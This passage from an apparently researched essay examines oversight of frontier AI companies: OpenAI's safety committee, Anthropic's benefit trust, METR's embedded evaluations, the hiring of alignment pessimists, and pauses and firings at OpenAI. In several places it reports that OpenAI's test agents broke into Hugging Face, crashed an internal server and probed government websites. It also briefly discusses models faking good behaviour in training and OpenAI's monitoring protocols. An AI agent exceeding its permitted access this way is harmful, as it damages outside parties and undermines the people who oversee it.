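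Without staff, the committee depends on the company to tell it when something is wrong. On 27 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's responders connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee about any of this before the break-in. The agents were running during internal testing, so a veto used only on releases would have come too late. The committee has a broader right to approve actions that affect safety and security, but OpenAI hasn't published what that covers.

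A hypothetical example shows how much information matters. If the committee learned about half of the company's dangerous plans and stopped 90% of those, it would stop 45% overall. More resolve could raise that to 50% at most, even if members stopped every dangerous plan they learned about. Learning about 80% of the plans would raise it to 72%, even if they still stopped only 90% of those.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

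Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors. Anthropic designed it as a body of five people with no financial stake, who would select a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. Some risk reports also need its approval, but it has no direct say in most releases. If the trustees thought a release reckless, they would have to rely on their directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace directors who refused.

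The trust, rather than executives or investors, chooses its new members. Trustees without shares have no financial reason to be hopeful about alignment, but people who choose their own successors may choose people who think like them. In January, the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has also announced the trust's appointment of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Neither is an alignment researcher, so they would need help to judge a technical argument about a model.

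Shareholders have always had a way around the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out three ways to amend the arrangement:

- The trustees and the shareholders both agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders agrees, with or without the trustees. The required share of votes grows over time.

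Anthropic included the third route as a failsafe because it saw the trust as an experiment that might go wrong. In June, Fortune (2026) called the investors' ability to end the arrangement a "kill switch".

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 changed the balance of control. Fortune later reported that, under the filing, the trust elects a majority of the board, a power that has no end date but can be amended. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

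If the founders' share counts in a vote on amending the trust, outside investors can no longer reach a supermajority without the founders, and the founders couldn't reach one alone. With a threshold of 75%, for example, the founders would need about half of the remaining votes. The trust would then be safer from investors who wanted faster growth, but more dependent on the goodwill of the founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive whose decisions the trust is supposed to oversee.

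### What METR found at Anthropic

Directors and trustees who lack technical staff could learn a lot from outside evaluators. In 2025, the nonprofit METR asked questions that exposed a mistake in Anthropic's pilot risk report. In 2026, it did much more detailed work at Anthropic to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, an acceleration that the employees who signed the July statement had warned about.

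Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times.

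One source of the estimate was an index that combines models' scores on many tests. By that measure, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was.

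METR also compared these findings with Anthropic's August risk report, which had a public version and a fuller private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version acknowledged AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

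The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Anthropic's doubts about the high figure partly excuse this, but the company gave the public only the reassuring side of an estimate it considered uncertain in both directions.

This was METR's second serious criticism of the same part of Anthropic's risk reports in six months. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Earlier research by METR had found that people give poorly calibrated estimates in such surveys.

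Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so METR evidently hadn't held its conclusion all along. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the findings meant that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed, so the filing doesn't show that METR persuaded the company.

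### Conclusions without the evidence

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

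That is a legitimate reason. A detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research could help rivals do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was investigating. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't suggest a better one without seeing the evidence.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

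In September, before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was premature to talk about "auditing" AI companies. Financial auditors check standard claims by settled methods, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. An evaluator's verdict is therefore an informed opinion, and its value to other people depends on how much of the reasoning they can examine. Cotra thinks that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

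Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted assessment to none. He suggested that Congress demand the full version. Lawmakers or regulators could then question the evidence without giving it to competitors.

### Access and independence

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access. Amodei committed Anthropic to "employee-like access", so that evaluators could report incidents and check whether the company was following its safety commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman made a similar public commitment for OpenAI on 12 September.

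Anthropic began giving a METR team this access within weeks. It announced this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, and said it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and workspace.

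Altman's promise has produced fewer visible results. Three days before he made it, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter in which it accused OpenAI of taking steps to limit independent accountability and asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, could see. In October, Korbak and colleagues were still urging OpenAI to follow through on Altman's commitment. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end METR's work or narrow its scope. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. If a company removes the person who answers an evaluator's questions, the evaluator can lose practical access even though the agreement remains in place.

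OpenAI has given outsiders access for particular projects. METR's *Updates* lists tests of internal monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic, and each test found gaps. Those tests lasted weeks, whereas Altman had promised ongoing access.

Evaluators who work more closely with a company can see more, but they also have more to lose by offending it. Money is the most obvious way to influence them. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts none from AI companies or from people who work at frontier ones. However, it uses significant free access to the companies' models. If a company withdrew that access, METR's work would be harder, though donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, and it could presumably pay for some access itself.

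Friendships between evaluators and AI company employees are harder to rule out. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not, partly because it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has also worked from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them probably know people who build them, so a strict rule against such ties could leave only evaluators who are independent but easy to mislead.

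Control over publication matters too. When METR reviewed another part of the August risk report, on misalignment, Anthropic could redact or veto the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and added that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that its feedback hadn't changed their conclusions. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analyses, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. It can still require METR to remove some sensitive details.

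Removing the company's veto is an important improvement because a veto distorts the public record even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. The public then sees two critical reviews out of eight, or 25%, when the true share is 40%. Evaluators who know about the veto may also soften a review to get it published.

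Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR differs in this respect from a bank supervisor, which a bank can't dismiss. METR's criticisms in May and November suggest that the threat of removal hasn't silenced it. Anthropic would attract suspicion if it removed METR after a bad review, though it could avoid some of that suspicion by letting an agreement expire or answering questions slowly.

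*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating serious concerns. Those procedures could also help the boards. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release but has no known staff of its own, so it could use findings from METR, which has technical staff and access but can't halt a release itself. Each company could guarantee evaluators the right to take their unredacted findings straight to the committee or the trust before a release. This wouldn't reveal anything to rivals, and executives couldn't choose which findings reached the directors or trustees.

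## Hiring and keeping people who expect alignment to fail

Outside evaluators usually see a company's plans late. Employees who expect alignment to fail could object while colleagues are still drafting those plans, and their objections would be sincere. Several well-known researchers who are pessimistic about alignment have taken jobs at frontier AI companies, and one of them leads the Anthropic team that reviews the company's risk reports. No public evidence shows that hiring any of them changed a decision to train or release a model.

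### Three careers

Evan Hubinger left OpenAI for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders are among the most pessimistic people in the field, and moved to Anthropic three years later, in January 2023. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2023), he wrote that he wanted to be "closer to the action" and that the move didn't reflect any particular change in his beliefs about AI safety. He thought Anthropic did some of the best safety research anywhere, but also that its work on more capable models increased competition between companies. The company's strategy seemed reasonable to him, though he was "quite uncertain". A year later he was running Anthropic's stress-testing team.

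Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where he wrote long reports on how AI might seize power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave. He spends much of the post on his reservations. He gives a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to try. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could, and judged it "nowhere near good enough".

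Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI for two years and resigned in 2024. He co-signed a letter, quoted by The Decoder, in which the signatories said they had joined to make OpenAI's systems safe and left because they "lost trust" in the company. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, putting about $2 million of equity at risk.

It's debatable whether Hubinger and Carlsmith count as alignment pessimists. Both say that nobody has an adequate plan for superintelligence, but neither rules out that someone could find one. Hubinger may not disagree with his employer, Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he places himself close to the view labeled as Anthropic's on his colleague Chris Olah's chart of how difficult alignment might be. Carlsmith more clearly disagrees, since he considers himself substantially more worried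 about misalignment than the typical Anthropic leader or employee.

### What a pessimist could add

In the experiments on dissent, sincere objectors prompted more original thinking than people assigned to object. A convinced pessimist also has a reason to keep working on a problem after the meeting ends, for example by running an experiment or asking for the data behind a reassuring chart.

Employees also see plans early and learn how the company works. Carlsmith had been writing about AI development from a distance, and he hoped that working at Anthropic would show him what his picture of alignment was missing. Hubinger expected closer contact with current models to improve both his theoretical and practical research. An outsider could make the same general argument about alignment but might not know which test the company was about to rely on.

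Colleagues may find a pessimist more credible if that person works outside the safety team. One commenter who disagreed with *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) replied that people can easily dismiss an "AI safety person" who warns of disaster, because worrying is that person's job. An engineer who builds the models and is still frightened of them is harder to dismiss, and may know about work that the safety team hasn't seen. The same commenter thought beliefs within an organisation tend to converge over time, so steady, persuasive warnings from some staff should leave the whole organisation more worried.

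If that's right, a company that wants to benefit from pessimists should spread them across the teams that train models, plan products and buy computing power. If they all worked in one safety department, the company could treat their views as that department's views.

### Who accepts the job

The people most opposed to building frontier AI won't apply for jobs building it. Carlsmith could take a job at Anthropic because he thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about one with it. He also thinks he could justifiably work at a company that did net harm if his own work there did good.

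Other pessimists reject both arguments. Some want to focus on restraining AI development through laws and treaties, and think they can do this better from outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith replies that restraint only provides time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. He adds that people inside a company can also support restraint, by sharing evidence of danger or backing regulation.

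People's views on whether pessimists should work at frontier AI companies affect who applies and who stays, whichever view is right. The pessimists who join would be useful for finding flaws in a safety test, but much less useful for questioning whether the company should be competing to build frontier AI.

Pessimists aren't necessarily cautious. Hubinger wrote in 2023 that because his estimates of the risk were on the pessimistic side, he thought "high-variance bets" could often make sense, such as building leading models to study them and influence other companies. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to leave the risk of catastrophe at 50% or 90%, an average of 70%. It would look attractive to someone who thinks the risk is already 80% and reckless to someone who thinks it is 10%. A board that hired pessimists expecting them to slow things down might find some of them arguing for a bold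 plan.

### Pay, colleagues and drifting views

Ellen objects to these jobs partly for psychological reasons. She argues that people who work long hours at a for-profit company, among colleagues paid the same way, find it hard to keep thinking clearly about safety. Their managers can also reassign them to work they never agreed to do.

Carlsmith took the first worry seriously. He had published his main views before joining Anthropic, which makes any later change easier to spot, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company. But he wouldn't promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something that justified it. That is reasonable, though if his views do move, neither he nor anyone else can easily tell whether he was persuaded by good reasons or just drifted toward the views around him.

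Hubinger's record gives a little evidence on whether pessimists drift towards their employer's view. When he reviewed his 2024 estimates of how training might go wrong, he lowered only the one for training on text alone, which he and his co-authors had already argued in early 2023 was unlikely to cause trouble. He had rated the risk of developers accidentally bringing out a harmful persona in the model at 10–15%, and he still thought they hadn't met the hard version of that problem. This looks more like following the evidence than drifting. However, he first gave these figures a year after joining Anthropic, so they can't show whether his views changed in that first year. He also runs a team whose job is to doubt, and pessimists elsewhere in the company may find it harder to stay pessimistic.

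The sharpest argument was about equity. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader named Adam asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it. He accepted them for now because of what he could donate and because he also cared about his own and his family's security. He said he might give them up later if his role or the situation changed.

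An Anthropic employee who owned shares said that the shares' value hardly affected their decisions, and that they never noticed thinking about it when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed and listed pressures that seemed stronger, including friends at work, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. They had also pledged half their shares to charity. That removes much of the personal gain, but a fall in the share price would still leave less for causes they care about.

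Owning shares might even help a pessimist persuade colleagues. One commenter imagined an employee telling the others that they should delay even though it would hurt everyone's equity, including the employee's own. Outsiders, though, would probably find a critic with no shares more believable.

As a possible remedy, Carlsmith mentioned paying safety staff, or everyone, the same total amount in cash. This would remove their stake in the share price without asking the people most worried about safety to accept less money. If only safety staff had to give up their shares, without compensation, researchers who cared about both safety and money would have a reason to work on making models more capable instead. Cash wouldn't remove every pressure, because employees could still fear losing a good salary.

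### Reassuring outsiders

Ellen also thinks that respected safety researchers help a company look responsible, which makes it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. On this view, even a pessimist who does excellent work could do harm, because the company benefits from their reputation whether or not it follows their advice. Ellen complained that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours added to this effect by advertising jobs at these companies to people who want to do good. 80,000 Hours replied that such jobs, even some outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers.

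Hubinger and Carlsmith both tried to limit how much reassurance people took from their joining Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that joining didn't mean he endorsed everything the company did. Carlsmith said he wrote his post partly to let people see how far his endorsement went. He admitted that his choice did imply some endorsement, since he felt better about working at Anthropic than at some of its competitors. But many more people will hear that someone known for worrying about AI has joined Anthropic than will read a long post explaining why.

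An employee can correct a false impression only if the employer allows it. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated what he could write publicly. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can write about anything else, including AI risk, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Other companies could offer the same terms to everyone they hire. But the terms don't let him write freely about whether the company listened to him, which would be the most useful testimony.

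The Anthropic employees who publicly backed Jacob Coxon also had some freedom to speak, and their message was not reassuring. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, their support set his resignation apart from earlier ones with similar warnings.

Hiring pessimists also takes them away from other organisations. Carlsmith acknowledged a concern that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety community, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He accepted that he was adding to the problem. The same person might be more useful at a government agency or an outside evaluator, where fewer people understand frontier models.

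### How many pessimists a company would have to hire

Colleagues can easily discount a single dissenter by listening politely and carrying on, as President Johnson's advisers did with George Ball, or by attributing the objections to temperament. A company that wanted pessimists in most of its important meetings would need many of them, and would have to replace those who left.

In the invented example from the opening section, 10% of optimists and 25% of pessimists leave each year. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees and wants to keep pessimists at 30% of staff, and that nobody leaves in the year they join.

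| | Stays at 1,000 | Doubles to 2,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists who leave | 25% of 300 = 75 | 75 |
| Pessimists it must hire | 75 | 600 − 225 = 375 |
| Optimists who leave | 10% of 700 = 70 | 70 |
| Optimists it must hire | 70 | 1,400 − 630 = 770 |
| Pessimists' share of new hires | 75 ÷ 145 = 52% | 375 ÷ 1,145 = 33% |

If the company stays the same size, more than half of its new hires must be pessimists to keep them at 30% of staff. Without a special effort, only 20% would be. The fast-growing company needs only 33%, because most of its hires fill new posts. But if it stopped growing and still hired 33% pessimists, their share of staff would eventually fall to about 16%, so rapid growth can hide a problem with keeping them.

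If pessimists left at the same rate as optimists, it would be enough in both cases for pessimists to make up 30% of hires. If hiring and departure rates didn't change, the company of constant size would settle at one pessimist for every ten optimists. Doubling the ratio of pessimists to optimists among new hires would raise that to two for every ten, and halving the rate at which pessimists leave would have the same effect.

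Retention matters more than hiring for who ends up in charge. Suppose 52% of the company's hires each year are pessimists, but it does nothing about their higher departure rate. Pessimists stay at 30% of all staff but make up only about 15% of those who have been there for ten years. If the company draws its senior managers from that group, about 85% of the candidates are optimists. If pessimists and optimists left at the same rate, a company with 30% pessimists overall would have 30% at every length of service.

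Money alone probably won't keep people who expect alignment to fail. Kokotajlo put his equity at risk, and Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Joe Benton describes a similar choice in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton, who commented on Hubinger's essay about alignment, left in late August 2026, shortly before Coxon, to join the evaluator METR. He believes competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face partly by luck.

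Kokotajlo left because he had lost trust in OpenAI, and Benton left because he wanted to hold companies to account from outside. To keep people like them, a company would have to convince them that their objections could still make a difference, and the most convincing way is to act on some. It could also keep them by offering interesting research and sympathetic colleagues, but then a low departure rate would not show whether they had any influence.

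Some employees may do more good by leaving than by staying. Benton, for example, will bring METR knowledge of how Anthropic works that few outside evaluators have.

### Does any company recruit for disagreement?

No frontier AI company appears to have said publicly that it recruits people because they expect alignment to fail. Anthropic comes closest. It gave Hubinger a team whose job is to attack its safety case, and it hired Carlsmith after he had published his disagreements, though accepting a candidate who disagrees is different from looking for one.

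Even Anthropic's stress-testing team seems to have recruited mainly for skill. When asked in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* what kind of candidates he wanted, Hubinger named experience in software engineering and machine learning research, and didn't mention their opinions. He may have assumed that anyone who wanted to break the company's safety methods would be sceptical enough. That's plausible, but such a person might also enjoy finding flaws and be confident that colleagues will fix them.

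Hubinger has looked for disagreement outside the company. In *evhub's Shortform*, he asked readers what Anthropic should do differently and promised to read every reply. He said they were welcome to suggest that Anthropic shut down, but that he had heard this before and didn't find it very useful. His response is understandable, because an employee trying to improve the company can't do much with that advice, but it also shows how a team can be open to criticism of almost everything except the company's existence.

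A company that did recruit for disagreement would have to deal with applicants who feigned pessimism because they knew the company wanted it. In the same interview, Hubinger compared an AI model that might fake good behaviour in training to a job seeker who pretends to share an employer's aims. A record of published views or past predictions is harder to fake, and Carlsmith's went back years. Relying on published work would favour people who are already known, so the company could also give candidates one of its old safety reports and ask what they think is wrong with it.

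### Decisions altered, not posts held

A pessimist's job title, team size and freedom to post criticism online show that a company tolerates them, but not that they change what it does. Hubinger thanks Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, among others for comments on his internal essay, so it reached senior people. But the public doesn't know whether it led Anthropic to move any staff or computing power to the hard problems he described. Carlsmith may have improved Claude's constitution, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the drafts. The clearest change related to Kokotajlo's case was OpenAI's retreat from its non-disparagement agreements, which came after he had left.

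Carlsmith lists many useful things Anthropic could do, such as sharing evidence of danger or calling for a pause, but he distrusts any story that depends on Anthropic doing them at great cost to its business. He also thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

Written records would help show whether pessimists influence large decisions. Before reading the pessimists' objections to a release, each executive would write down what they intended to do and why, then record the actual decision afterwards. If an executive had planned to release a model in March but delayed it until someone reran a test, the objections probably mattered. If the intended and actual decisions matched every time over several years, despite serious objections, the pessimists would have had little effect at that stage. An outside evaluator could keep the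 records so that nobody rewrote them later.

A company makes too few major releases for a statistical comparison, but it makes hundreds of smaller decisions, such as how to test a safeguard or which internal systems an AI agent can use. It could randomly assign the plans for these decisions to reviewers who had recorded pessimistic views about alignment or to equally skilled reviewers who hadn't. Suppose each group reviewed 50 plans, and the company changed 15 after the pessimists' reviews and 5 after the others'. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

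More changes to a plan aren't necessarily better, because a reviewer who objected to everything would also prompt many. The company could plant known flaws in some of the plans, then count how many each group found and how many sound plans each group wrongly criticised. If the pessimists found more of the planted flaws without raising many more false alarms, the company would have a good reason to recruit them. If both groups did equally well, it might gain more from training all its reviewers than from choosing them for their beliefs.

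## Whether dissent survives commercial pressure in AI companies

A company that has listened to its pessimists for years might still ignore them if a delay would cost it billions. OpenAI's record offers the most evidence on this question, because its disputes have been the most public. It has broken up safety teams and dismissed people who worked on safety, but in August 2026 it also held back its largest planned training run while its closest rival said it didn't need to pause. Anthropic has dropped the safety promise that could have cost it the most money.

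### The 2023 board crisis and the end of Superalignment

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying it could no longer trust him to be candid. Most of the company's employees threatened to quit unless he returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors left. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) attributes the revolt partly to employees' shares, which would be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI kept growing like an ordinary start-up. Staff also had reason to object because the board had explained very little. Whatever the employees' motives, the directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't keep him out, because the company would have been worth very little without its staff.

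Four months before the crisis, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because the same amount would be only 5% of OpenAI's computing power if the total quadrupled. OpenAI also set no yearly amount, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was keeping the promise.

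Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He said the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had existed for ten months. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that CEO Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied publicly that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy".

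Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that OpenAI was probably the best place in the world to work on alignment, so researchers worried about AI would leave only if the company had abandoned that work. Leike weakened this argument by joining Anthropic the month he left OpenAI, since he evidently thought it was a better place. But his complaint about computing power was specific, and OpenAI could have answered it by publishing how much his team had received.

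Departing employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because those who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI began removing the harshest terms after the news site Vox reported on them, and it set up an anonymous hotline for concerns. Platformer noted that the employees who complained publicly that June gave few details. They may have had little to report, or their contracts may have stopped them from saying more. Such contracts make it hard to judge from employees' silence whether a company has much to hide.

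OpenAI employees faced restraints beyond their contracts. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over which research on AI's risks was fit to publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish it. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### Reorganisations in 2026

OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in early 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Joshua Achiam, its leader, became the company's "chief futurist". Dataconomy reported that OpenAI told reporters this was routine restructuring and the staff would do similar work in their new posts. The team had promoted OpenAI's mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone. It wasn't a technical alignment team, so its closure is weak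 evidence about how thoroughly OpenAI tests its models.

A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, matters more. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), TNW admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Both sides agree that senior people in existing teams now handle separate risks, but they disagree about whether what remains is still one team.

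Specialists who work alongside engineers may spot problems sooner, and managers can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. But specialists may find it harder to object if they depend on the people building the product, as safety staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did before the Challenger launch. Their pay and reporting lines therefore matter more than the team's name.

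Several senior people also left OpenAI that summer, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Achiam. Their reasons may have had little to do with safety. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had fired a top safety executive who opposed its plan to offer erotica in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". OpenAI later postponed the feature indefinitely, so her position at least partly prevailed.

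### Anthropic's change to its framework

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards ready for them. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also allows for a delay if Anthropic's leaders think that the company is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

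Jared Kaplan cited pressure from competitors. Anthropic also argued that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

These are serious reasons, and a company that knows it won't keep a promise should withdraw it openly. But competitors were always likely to carry on, so a promise to stop was valuable mainly because it would apply even then. Anthropic changed the rule before the rule ever required it to stop training. A condition about being in the lead is also easy to escape. Each company knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at its rivals', so two companies could both carry on because each believed the other was ahead.

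### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its training. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time.

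OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had slowed Astra's release on 7 August because it couldn't rule out the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

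Later tests showed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model's safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, after introducing stricter security and alignment requirements.

OpenAI acted before it had proof of danger, unlike Thiokol's managers, who approved the Challenger launch because they lacked such proof. OpenAI's new monitoring rules also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

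The slowdown was expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and said the security work had caused great expense and delay. The slowdown also came at a bad time commercially. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue, which had grown 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI therefore slowed down without waiting for its main rival, which the competition explanation alone wouldn't predict.

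Some online commenters suspected that OpenAI was using safety to excuse a training run that had gone badly. Yicai noted that outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a pause was for safety or to cover a failed run. OpenAI's published test results are consistent with its account of a dangerous model, but the company produced those results itself. Altman said the pause would affect later releases and that he still expected a new model soon, which limited the immediate loss.

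It is even less clear whether internal dissent caused the pause. OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. It had kept such tests running despite earlier warning signs, and didn't halt them until its agents had harmed another company. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that members of OpenAI's technical staff had told a security conference in early August that testing was slowing while they improved security. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but conceded that the incident had made them more urgent (Fortune, 2026).

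OpenAI paused training in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months. The second pause suggests that the first was more than a one-off gesture, but both followed trouble outside the company.

### The October dismissals

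On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It alleged they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

They replied a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and each also posted a short account. The accounts describe three rather different cases.

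- Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. The letter argues that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing the rules for it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
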